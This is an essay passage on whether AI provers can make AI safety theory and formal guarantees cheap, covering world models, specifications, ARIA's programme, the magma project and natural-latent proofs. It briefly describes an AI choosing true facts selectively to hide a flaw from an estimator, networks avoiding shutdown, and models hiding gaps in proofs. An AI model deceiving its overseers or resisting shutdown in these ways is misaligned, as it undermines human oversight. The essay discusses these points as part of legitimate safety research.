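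Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a general procedure that takes a quantity and a collection of arguments and returns the best estimate of the quantity given those arguments. They list conditions that a good estimator should meet and show that one simple candidate is inadequate. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians consider reasonable but doesn't produce bad estimates when given spurious ones.

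A spurious argument can mislead an estimator even if every fact in it is true. Suppose the 10,000 effects add up to 1, and someone points out only 1,000 positive ones, which add up to 10. A naive estimator assumes that the other 9,000 cancel out, so it returns 10. An AI that wanted to hide a flaw could choose its facts in the same way, so it would be dangerous to rely on an estimator that ignored this possibility.

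### Where cheap proofs would help

Automated provers could quickly show which assumptions a theorem about idealized agents needs. The counterexample with negative rewards takes only a few lines, and a prover that dropped Krakovna and Kramár's assumptions one at a time would probably find it. Turner and colleagues hoped for versions of their theorems that cover environments that are only roughly symmetrical and agents with a limited view of their surroundings. Much of this work is ordinary mathematics with clear targets. But no proof can show that trained networks have goals, or that training selects among the compatible goals at random. To find out, researchers could train many networks that differ only in their random starting weights, put them in the same unfamiliar situation, and count how many avoid shutdown.

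For theorems about actual networks, the proof's length is often a bigger problem than the difficulty of finding it. Computers can check very long proofs, such as Alpöge's 17 million lines, but no improvement in provers would shorten a proof that has to check 10¹⁸ cases. AI would help more by finding explanations of how a network works. People could use explanations from an AI they don't trust, because a wrong explanation would weaken the verifier's guarantee but not make it invalid. Part of interpretability, which now depends heavily on human judgement, would then become a search with a score that a machine can check.

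The score has to measure something people can define. The largest number in a list is easy to define, so a wrong answer is too. There is no comparable formula for an honest answer to an open-ended question, and a proof about a deployed system would also need a model of the world around it. Heuristic estimators need a definition as well. A prover can check a proposed estimator against Christiano and colleagues' conditions and search for spurious arguments that lead it to bad estimates, but people still have to decide which arguments count as spurious.

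## Can AI make world models and safety specifications cheap?

A proof about a trained network covers what the network outputs, but people also want to know how those outputs will affect the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals for extending guarantees to these effects. Each proposal has three parts. The world model formally describes the environment in which the system acts, and the safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

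Dalrymple and colleagues think powerful AI should meet the same safety standards as other dangerous technology. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. AI provers are now good enough that finding proofs may not be the main obstacle to a similar theory for AI. Somebody still has to write the world model and the specification, and the hope is that AI can do much of that too.

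### A tank with an alarm

Suppose a tank holds 100 liters. When the water reaches 90 liters, an alarm closes the inlet valve within 3 minutes. The world model contains these facts about the alarm and the valve, and also caps the inflow at 2 liters a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. After the alarm, at most 3 × 2 = 6 more liters can come in, so the level never passes 96. Lean accepts the argument:

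```lean
theorem never_above_96 (start inflow minutes : Nat)
    (alarm : start ≤ 90) (cap : inflow ≤ 2) (valve : minutes ≤ 3) :
    start + inflow * minutes ≤ 96 := by
  have added := Nat.mul_le_mul cap valve
  omega
```

Suppose a storm raises the inflow to 4 liters a minute. If the valve takes the full 3 minutes, 12 liters come in, which brings the level to 102, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, because it only covers inflows of up to 2 liters a minute.

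The proof is still useful because it shows which assumption failed and how much margin the design had. With an inflow of r liters a minute, the level can reach 90 + 3r, so the tank is safe as long as r is at most 3⅓. A designer who expects worse storms could set the alarm at 85 liters, which would make the tank safe for inflows of up to 5 liters a minute.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of caution in this way. They also suggest monitoring a deployed system for signs that its model is wrong. For example, a flow meter could close the valve whenever the inflow exceeds 2 liters a minute. The valve would still need up to 3 minutes to close, so at 4 liters a minute the meter would have to trigger it before the level passed 88.

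A guarantee can also account for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each time step, a plan that is provably safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank's model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, the plan is guaranteed only about a 69% chance of staying safe for ten years. Somebody also has to estimate the 1 in 10,000, and Lean can't check that estimate.

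The specification may be wrong even if the model is perfect. A controller that keeps the valve shut forever will never let the tank overflow, but the houses that depend on the tank will run out of water.

### Why AI would have to write the models

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a model by hand gives the best understanding of its assumptions. They doubt this approach will work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or ecosystems, which are too complicated to describe accurately by hand.

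One alternative is to have a language model write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that can include random choices. Experts can then read and correct the code. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the main difficulty is making the program's predictions accurate. Another option is to learn from data which of many possible theories are likely to be true. But many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, and the ideal method for avoiding this takes too much computation to carry out exactly. For example, an AI that had seen ten years of records in which the inflow never exceeded 2 liters might well write 2 into the tank's model as the maximum, which would fit all the data but be too low in a bad storm.

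People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behavior would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas. They suggest listing a range of possible human actions and proving that the system is safe for all of them. But a list that is too broad can make the proof impossible. For example, if it allows a person to step in front of a household robot at any moment, no controller can guarantee that the two never collide.

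Specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. Suppose we want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Simpler substitutes for harm tend to fail once a capable system optimizes for them, just as correlation failed as a definition of leaking a secret.

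Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them, and finding cases where two candidates conflict. They rank specifications by how much safety each would provide, and one of the higher levels consists of parts that AI writes and people audit. Even if this works, it makes specifications easy to write but not easy to check.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want people to keep more control over the specification. Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. They want computer chips that run a program only if it has such a proof, and similar locks on drones, laboratories and factories. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. Under their plan,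 the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the deployed programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. An AI would discover a useful algorithm, people would specify what the program must do, and AI would then write the code and the proof. AGI would help people make sure the specification leaves out nothing important. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. After the proofs of 2026, writing the specification looks at least as hard, and it may require more help than they expected.

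### How ARIA changed its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a research program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* sets out the original plan. Researchers would contain a powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organization to develop the machine learning for this. It also planned AI assistants to help people write and review world models and specifications.

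In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants.

ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. The agency had wrongly assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

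The revised plan of May 2026, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". The plan also changed because Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. The program will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

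Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore funds tools that help people turn informal aims into specifications and find edge cases and hidden assumptions in them. It also funds research on whose preferences a specification should reflect when people disagree about acceptable risks, a question that a better prover can't resolve.

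ARIA's experience supports the optimists about proof automation, since the agency decided it no longer needed to fund that work. Its experience with world models is less encouraging. The first projects are now about software, although Ammann still hopes to move to energy, transport and medical devices. In September 2026 ARIA used its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system they build.

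### Proving a specification and writing one

An AI may be good at writing software or proofs without being good at writing specifications. Ammann cites the MirrorCode benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. MirrorCode measures how well the model writes code, and Ammann argues that our ability to verify such code has not kept pace.

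Scores for proving have risen quickly too. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath proof assistant's library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022. By 2026 provers were settling open conjectures. In all these cases the prover received a finished statement, and its score doesn't measure whether that statement was faithful to its intended meaning.

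These are results about mathematics, but a proof that a program is correct has the same form. The difference is that a new program often needs a new specification, which nobody has vetted. Suppose we ask an AI to specify a program that sorts lists of numbers, and it requires only that the output be in increasing order:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

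theorem lazy_program_sorts : Sorts (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program in the theorem ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program meets the specification. A faithful specification would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A benchmark that gave the AI credit for every program proven to meet its specification would count this as a success.

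Researchers could measure faithfulness separately by writing some correct programs and some subtly wrong ones, then counting how often a specification accepts the correct programs and rejects the wrong ones. This works well for sorting, where people know which programs are wrong, but it would be much harder for harmful advice.

Sometimes an existing program can serve as most of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating code from C into Rust. The new program has to do the same as the old one, so nobody needs to describe its purpose from scratch. But they also want the new program to be free of certain security flaws, so if the old program has such a flaw, somebody must decide which of its behavior to keep.

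*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, describes what this work was like in 2025. The author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to formalize a paper he had co-written years earlier about programs whose parts run at the same time. That paper gives each part of a program permissions that control what it may do, and proves theorems about programs that respect them.

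The author had earlier tried AI models built to prove single Lean theorems, but they didn't help much, because proving is only one of his five tasks. He also has to work out which concepts the theory needs, express them in Lean, break large theorems into lemmas, and find out why Lean has rejected something. These tasks affect one another. For example, one theorem turned out to be false because of how he and Claude had defined a basic type, so they had to replace the type and rewrite several definitions and proofs. Claude first took an approach that didn't work, then succeeded on its second attempt under close supervision.

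Claude wrote almost all the code. The author had it draft a plan, state each theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and fill in the proofs later. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean. Claude occasionally got a large task right on the first try, but it usually needed a few corrections, and fairly often it kept retrying the same failing approach.

The mistakes that wasted the most time were rare ones that Lean didn't reject. Claude would get a concept wrong, write the error into a comment, and later treat the comment as true. The author needed his expertise to find and undo these mistakes. He thinks the project took longer than it would have by hand, mainly because of them.

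He trusts the theorems because Lean has checked them, but he is less confident about the definitions. He says these make up more than 60% of the code, though he also counts about 1,232 lines of proof, which would be nearly half. To be certain, he would have to audit the whole formalization. His account covers one project with a 2025 model, and newer models are probably much faster, but he would still have to do that audit. He had also helped write the paper being formalized, while an engineer who asks an AI for a model of a power grid may have no paper to compare it with.

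### Does the model match the world?

Ammann replies to several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She writes that the most substantive critiques she knows of are an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software. Both critics like formal verification but think its supporters promise too much.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars as an example. NASA's engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave roughly 80% of it.

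Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but more accurate. Every other safety strategy also depends on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. They add that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models should be too.

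The last reply is the weakest. An attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, and can choose a plan whose results are easy to predict, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every serious harm a plan might cause, including unintended side effects. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model only moves the problem, because its builders must still convince everybody that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time discussing which threats they are worried about and why. This is a fair complaint about a model that nobody can check. In simple cases, though, people can learn things from a formal model that they might miss in a discussion, such as the exact inflow at which a tank becomes unsafe.

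He also objects that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Proposals of this kind can often avoid this problem by checking the AI's output instead. If an AI writes a twenty-line valve controller, the verifier only has to check the controller. But many AI products have no such short output to check. A chatbot's next answer depends on all its weights, and harmful advice is hard to define even in a one-sentence answer.

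### Can a machine prove that DNA is harmless?

The two sides disagree most sharply about the DNA synthesizer. Hatfield-Dodds says proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson compares the task with the best simulations available. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do all its damage. A simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body that biologists can't yet make.

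Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds did not invent the strong claim they criticize, though a commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking a much stronger proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a person. But in a longer example in the same paper, they call for an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Tegmark and Omohundro want design software that rejects any molecule it can't prove safe for humans.

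The narrow version could be quite simple. For example, the specification might be that the machine never makes a sequence containing any 50-letter stretch from a list of known pathogens. A program can compare each order with the list, and a proof assistant can check that the program never misses a match. The proof would not cover a new virus that shares no such stretch with the list, which is the kind people fear AI will design. The program would still stop someone from ordering smallpox, provided that smallpox is on the list and the machine runs the verified program.

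Dickson doubts that buyers could confirm this last condition. A proof describes a design, but the actual machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof is about the system that is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to address this by building machines from simple verified parts that reveal tampering. Ammann's 2026 plan lists the problem as one that still needs work, so ARIA and Dickson largely agree on this point.

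### Guarantees or estimates?

Dickson also accuses the supporters of promising a zero failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can refer to the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require guaranteeing that nothing will ever go wrong. He is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept upper bounds on the probability of failure and recommend combining their methods with ordinary testing. Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they call their approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

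But using probabilities doesn't remove Dickson's worry. If engineers estimate the chance of a storm, any bound they derive from it is also an estimate, even if they formally prove every step of the derivation. Calling the bound a guarantee is reasonable only if everyone remembers that it depends on the original estimate.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* goes further, calling it laughable to claim that we can build models that are cautious enough to be right and still precise enough to be useful. The commenter may well be right about economies and human bodies, but we can build such models of water tanks. The commenter also thinks that monitoring a deployed system is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is.

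Tegmark and Omohundro hope that more advanced AI will overcome the remaining difficulties. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but he saw little sign that it would help with modeling. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, so adding AI systems at the level of human experts might not change much. He therefore expected major help only from superhuman AI, by which time it would be too late. This argument underestimates how much a very large number of fast experts could do. But the mathematical results of 2026 aren't evidence against his view of modeling, because modeling biology requires measurements, unlike proving theorems.

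### Where both sides expect success

Both sides expect formal verification to work well for software. Dickson thinks developers should keep proving that important programs are free of internal bugs, especially as AI begins to run power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified tools and software. Tegmark and Omohundro list easier early projects, including secure communication systems and computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Dalrymple suggests a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections now used between parts of the power grid or air traffic control.

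Software is a favorable case because people designed the world it runs in. A programming language has exact rules, so the world model can be accurate, and "nobody gets in without a valid key" is a short specification that most people would accept. In a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, teams of attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems with verified components, including a helicopter with a crew, but could not compromise those components. Verifying software has taken far more work as systems grew, but AI could reduce that work.

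Proofs have a narrower role in machines that move. Dickson expects self-driving cars and drones to prove things about their own approximate models while they operate, which should save lives but not guarantee that they never crash. Models have limits even for software, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

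Hatfield-Dodds doesn't think verified software can replace other work on AI safety. He doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using neural networks for them. People can also turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. A verified login system would keep such an agent out of computers for which it has no credentials, but people would need a specification of good use to prove that the agent uses its credentials well.

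## How could alignment theory be organised as a large machine-assisted project?

An AI prover can work on thousands of statements at once, but somebody has to write the statements, divide up the work and check that the pieces fit together. Mathematicians tried one way of doing this in the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao and others launched on 25 September 2024. More than fifty people, most of whom didn't know each other well, used Lean and several other programs to answer about 22 million small questions in algebra.

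### Twenty-two million questions

A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one. The operation doesn't have to follow any rules. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of these laws, volunteers asked whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

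For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One counterexample has only two elements, true and false, and an operation that gives false only when both inputs are true. Lean can check this by trying every case, which is what `decide` tells it to do:

```lean
theorem commutative_not_associative :
    ∃ op : Bool → Bool → Bool,
      (∀ x y, op x y = op y x) ∧
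      ¬ ∀ x y z, op x (op y z) = op (op x y) z :=
  ⟨fun x y => !(x && y), by decide⟩
```

Machines settled nearly all of the questions by this or similarly simple methods. A program checked every magma with two to four elements, about 4.3 billion of them, in 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these magmas refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. To prove the true ones, the volunteers used automated provers such as Prover9, which search for proofs by fixed logical rules and contain no language model.

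Most answers also followed from others. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Lean therefore had to check only direct proofs that 10,657 implications were true and 586,925 were false, and ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest.

Searching through small magmas fails when every counterexample is infinite. For example, the law x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z) implies x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x in all finite magmas, but not in all infinite ones. The volunteers showed this with the operation x ◇ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋ on the integers, where ⌊y/2⌋ is y/2 rounded down. This operation obeys the first law but breaks the second when x = 1, because 1 ◇ 1 = 2, 2 ◇ 1 = 4, 1 ◇ 4 = 0 and 0 ◇ 1 = 0, while the law requires the result to be 1.

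About two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took people several months to disprove, and the Lean proof, by several authors, is just over 4,000 lines long. The volunteers answered the last of the 22 million questions on 14 April 2025. They also asked the same questions about finite magmas only, where one implication and its mirror image are still unresolved.

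Language models contributed little to the project. They helped write the code for its websites, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. On the hard cases, they suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of. A similar project would probably rely on AI far more today, given how much AI provers improved in 2026.

### How strangers shared the work

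In the Polymath projects, which began in 2009, mathematicians collaborated on open problems through blogs and wikis, and human moderators had to check the contributions. Marblestone argued in Asterisk that proof assistants remove this bottleneck, because people can build on each other's work without trusting or even fully understanding it.

The organizers of the Equational Theories Project posted tasks on GitHub. A volunteer claimed a task by commenting on it, and a script stopped anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When the volunteer submitted Lean code, a server compiled it and ran additional checkers before a maintainer reviewed it. In an earlier project, Tao had tracked the claims by hand, which took a lot of his time. According to Bolan and colleagues, the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated system.

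The maintainers still had plenty to do, because Lean couldn't check whether a definition was right, or whether a small bug in a script had produced a long list of wrong conjectures for people to waste time on. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the senior scientists in a large laboratory, who need to understand the whole project but spend most of their time organizing other people's work. There were too few maintainers at the start, so the volunteers built their own theory of "free magmas" before anyone noticed that Mathlib already had one, and by then the volunteers' version wasn't worth replacing.

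It is also hard to tell in advance how big a task is. In slides from a talk, Tao (2025) notes that the deepest parts of a proof can be easy to formalize while "obvious" steps take real effort. The last step completed in his earlier project was a proof that the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} have no elements in common.

### Does alignment theory have the same features?

All 22 million questions had the same form, and stating them took very few definitions. This uniformity also let a small neural network trained on 1% of the answers predict others with 99.3% accuracy. A future project could use such a network to decide what a prover should try first.

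Alignment theory has no common form like this. Theorems about debate concern the number of queries to an oracle, theorems about power-seeking concern Markov decision processes, and theorems about natural latents rely on Shannon's information theory. In Tao's earlier project, people spent much of the first few days agreeing on how to express Shannon entropy in Lean. People working on an alignment project would have to settle similar definitions for each area.

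The questions about magmas were also mostly independent, and they ranged from trivial to extremely hard. A technique that failed on a hard implication might still settle thousands of easier ones, so hardly any effort was wasted. Bolan and colleagues contrast this with traditional mathematics, where people work on a few very hard problems and a partial solution often has little value. Alignment theory mostly looks like traditional mathematics in this respect, though the next example shows that a single problem can sometimes be split into parts.

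Proofs in alignment theory would be as easy to check as those in the magma project, but it would take more work to check that the formal statements are right. Suppose 20 researchers each write 1,000 questions and an AI formalizes them. If a person needs ten minutes to confirm that each formal statement matches its question, checking them all takes more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. The magma project avoided most of this work because a single Lean command turned each equation into a formal statement.

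Finally, a public web page showed how many implications were proved, conjectured or unknown. The main job was done when the number of unknown implications reached zero. Researchers could make such a page for a single research agenda, but not for alignment theory as a whole, because they disagree about which problems need solving.

### The question bank

Around the turn of 2025, an undergraduate published *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, which urged alignment theorists to prepare for AI systems that could write excellent Lean proofs, perhaps within months. The student wanted researchers to agree on formal definitions in every area of the field first and leave known theorems for later. Each researcher would also write a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would lose a week or two deciding what to ask when a strong prover came out. The student insisted on formal proofs because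 models at the time tended to hide or play down gaps in their arguments.

A reader asked what the question bank looked like so far, and the student replied that it didn't exist, because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet." The student had spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalized most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria, probabilistic networks and much of computational complexity. The student started a library to formalize them, but winter break had ended and the library had quickly grown too large for one person.

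Lean itself has had much more support. The nonprofit that develops it received $5 million from Simons Foundation International alone, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

With AI, the student's library would now take much less work to write. The company Theorem says its AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from another proof assistant into Lean with about two days of human work, a job that would have taken people an estimated 2.75 years. Theorem was describing its own product. The textbook was also already formal, so the AI didn't have to choose any definitions.

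Kevin Buzzard needed a piece of theory for his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he describes having language models write it up in English and giving the result to Logos, a group with an AI tool for writing Lean. By the next day Logos had found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. Writing an alignment library this way might reveal mistakes in the papers it was based on. But the people writing it would still have to persuade other researchers to use the same definitions, which was the first thing the student asked for.

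### Natural latents, wrong and then right

The best-documented use of AI provers on an alignment problem concerns natural latents. The open question about them from the survey of which results can be machine-checked now has an answer.

*$500 Bounty Problem* illustrates the question with a coin that has a label giving its bias. Somebody tosses the coin 200 times and then another 200 times. Like the bias of the die in the earlier example, the label is roughly a natural latent. It is called stochastic because neither batch reveals exactly what the label says. Whether the bias is above or below 50% is closer to a deterministic latent, since either batch usually reveals it, but it explains less of what the batches have in common. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether a good stochastic latent guarantees a deterministic one that isn't much worse.

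In April 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They announced a second prize in May, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, and said they might also pay for important intermediate steps and for counterexamples. In August they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected the result to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents.

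Their proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). In the coin example, suppose we throw away the label and draw a new one at random, using only the information about the bias in the second batch. According to the lemma, the first batch would still contain almost as much information about the new label as both batches together. Jeremy Gillen commented that part of the argument felt like magic, which made him suspicious of it. In September, the post introducing their paper *Natural Latents* described the theorem as proved. In October, Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that Wentworth and Lorell's lemma was false, which left the theorem unproved.

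Lorell soon proved a similar lemma, using a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, but this did not repair the original theorem. If he and Wentworth had tried to formalize the first lemma before publishing it, they would have got stuck at the faulty step.

In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, after spending about a month trying different ways to get language models to formalize and prove the theorem in Lean. In its new form, the theorem is that for any latent of two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most C times as large, where C is a fixed number. C is 1,771 in Lorell's proof and was 9 in the flawed one. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the new proof only guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below about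 1.8 bits, which is more than the information in a coin toss.

Readers then competed to lower the number. They got it to 698, then 517, then 96, and one of them combined several people's work into a Lean proof that C can be less than 7. Lorell had guessed from numerical tests that the true value was about 1.84, but readers found an example that requires C to be more than 2. Nobody planned this, but it worked for much the same reasons as the magma project. The statement was fixed, everyone could see the current record, and Lean could check whether a new proof was correct.

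Lean couldn't check whether the formal statement matched the intended conjecture, and attempts to check this had mixed results. One reader had formalised the conjecture by hand before seeing Lorell's version. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof also proved the reader's version, and comparator accepted it. This is very good evidence that the formal statement is faithful. Another contributor extended the theorem to any number of variables, read through the definitions and was happy with them, but later noticed that the proof was about a weaker kind of natural latent than intended and had to extend it.

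Claude Opus 5 also found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture. A reader had hoped for a deterministic latent that explains at least as much of what the two variables share as the stochastic one does, with only a limited increase in the remaining error. Let X be a coin toss and Y a noisy copy of it, and let the stochastic latent show X 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. This explains 1% of what X and Y share, with 1% of the error of always showing X. A deterministic latent can't show X at random times, so explaining even that 1% means at least 100 times the stochastic latent's error. The ratio grows without limit as the percentage shrinks towards zero.

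This is a real success on a problem for which two specialists had published a wrong proof. But another reader had spent about three weeks trying to do the same thing with Anthropic's model Fable, and gave up after Fable kept finding and fixing flaws in its own argument. Lorell's proof is also so ugly that he declined to write it out in prose, and he still wants one that people can learn from. One of the most active participants said the problem isn't particularly important compared with much of the rest of the research agenda, even though Wentworth and Lorell had called it a bottleneck a year earlier. The problem may have attracted more effort than its importance justified because it was clearly stated.

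### Two funded attempts

Beyond natural latents, there are few public examples of AI provers settling open alignment questions. That may change soon, because this work now has substantial funding. Resolution is a new nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Its research directors will report to Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the debate theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million of the grant is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

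Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments and expects to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders think theory makes automation easier because a proof helps researchers tell real progress from apparent progress. They also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models have worse judgement about this than the best people. They therefore expect people and AI to start by building a large body of work together, rather than AI working alone through a list of problems.

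Resolution might still be able to divide some of its work as the magma project did. Its founders note that research on heuristic arguments, estimates that could replace proofs about networks, has been producing conjectures in complexity theory. Specialists who know nothing about alignment could work on these conjectures.

A much smaller project is closer to what the student proposed. Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* describes a plan to build, between August and November 2026, an open Lean library for the theory of how transformers work. The plan begins with the precise question of how many attention heads a transformer needs to compute a given true-or-false function. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The team has raised $17,800 from one funder and $1,920 from another.

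The team acknowledges two risks in its proposal. The AI agents may need so much steering that they save no time, and results about attention heads may not combine into anything useful once the team adds the other parts of a transformer. The magma project did not face the second risk, because an answer about two laws was useful by itself.

### Where to start

Natural latents are an obvious place to start, because their definitions are already in Lean and a group of people knows how to work with them. That group could look for simpler proofs and better constants, and perhaps extend the results to hierarchies of concepts.

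Theorems about shutdown and power-seeking would suit the magma approach even better. Each depends on several assumptions, for example that the agent is patient, that it acts optimally, or that no reward is negative. Ten assumptions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For each combination, either most goals favor avoiding shutdown or there is an environment where they don't. As with the magmas, most answers would follow from others. If one set of assumptions guarantees the result, so does every set that contains it, and a counterexample to one set is also a counterexample to every subset. A program could search small environments for counterexamples, just as the volunteers searched small magmas. The project would show which assumptions the result needs, but not which ones hold for trained networks.

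Researchers could treat competing definitions in the same way. The volunteers didn't have to agree on which of the 4,694 laws was the most interesting, because they mapped the implications between all of them. Alignment theorists disagree about what a corrigible agent should do, but they could collect the proposed requirements and work out which ones imply or contradict which others. Many proposals would probably be worthless. In the magma project, 1,496 of the laws turned out to be equivalent to x = y, which holds only in a magma with a single element. A comparable definition of corrigibility would be one that only an agent that does nothing can satisfy.

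Researchers would have to state definitions in one common model before they could compare them, perhaps an agent with finitely many states, a button and an off state. A few people would have to choose this model carefully before inviting anyone else, since early design choices proved hard to undo in the magma project. Researchers would have to postpone questions about counterfactuals in decision theory, because there is still no agreed way to state them formally.

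The project would also have to decide when to bring in the provers. The volunteers developed an elaborate theory of one law, number 854, and later found finite counterexamples that made part of it unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues point out that if the counterexamples had come first, nobody would have found the theory. They suspect they also missed some interesting proofs by using automated provers early, and they suggest revisiting parts of the map to look for them. Alignment theorists need new concepts more than algebraists do, so they might set aside some questions for people to try first.

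## Does the number of proved theorems measure progress?

A project like the magma map produces large numbers of theorems, and the people who fund or follow it will want to count them. Mathematicians are already arguing about what such counts are worth.

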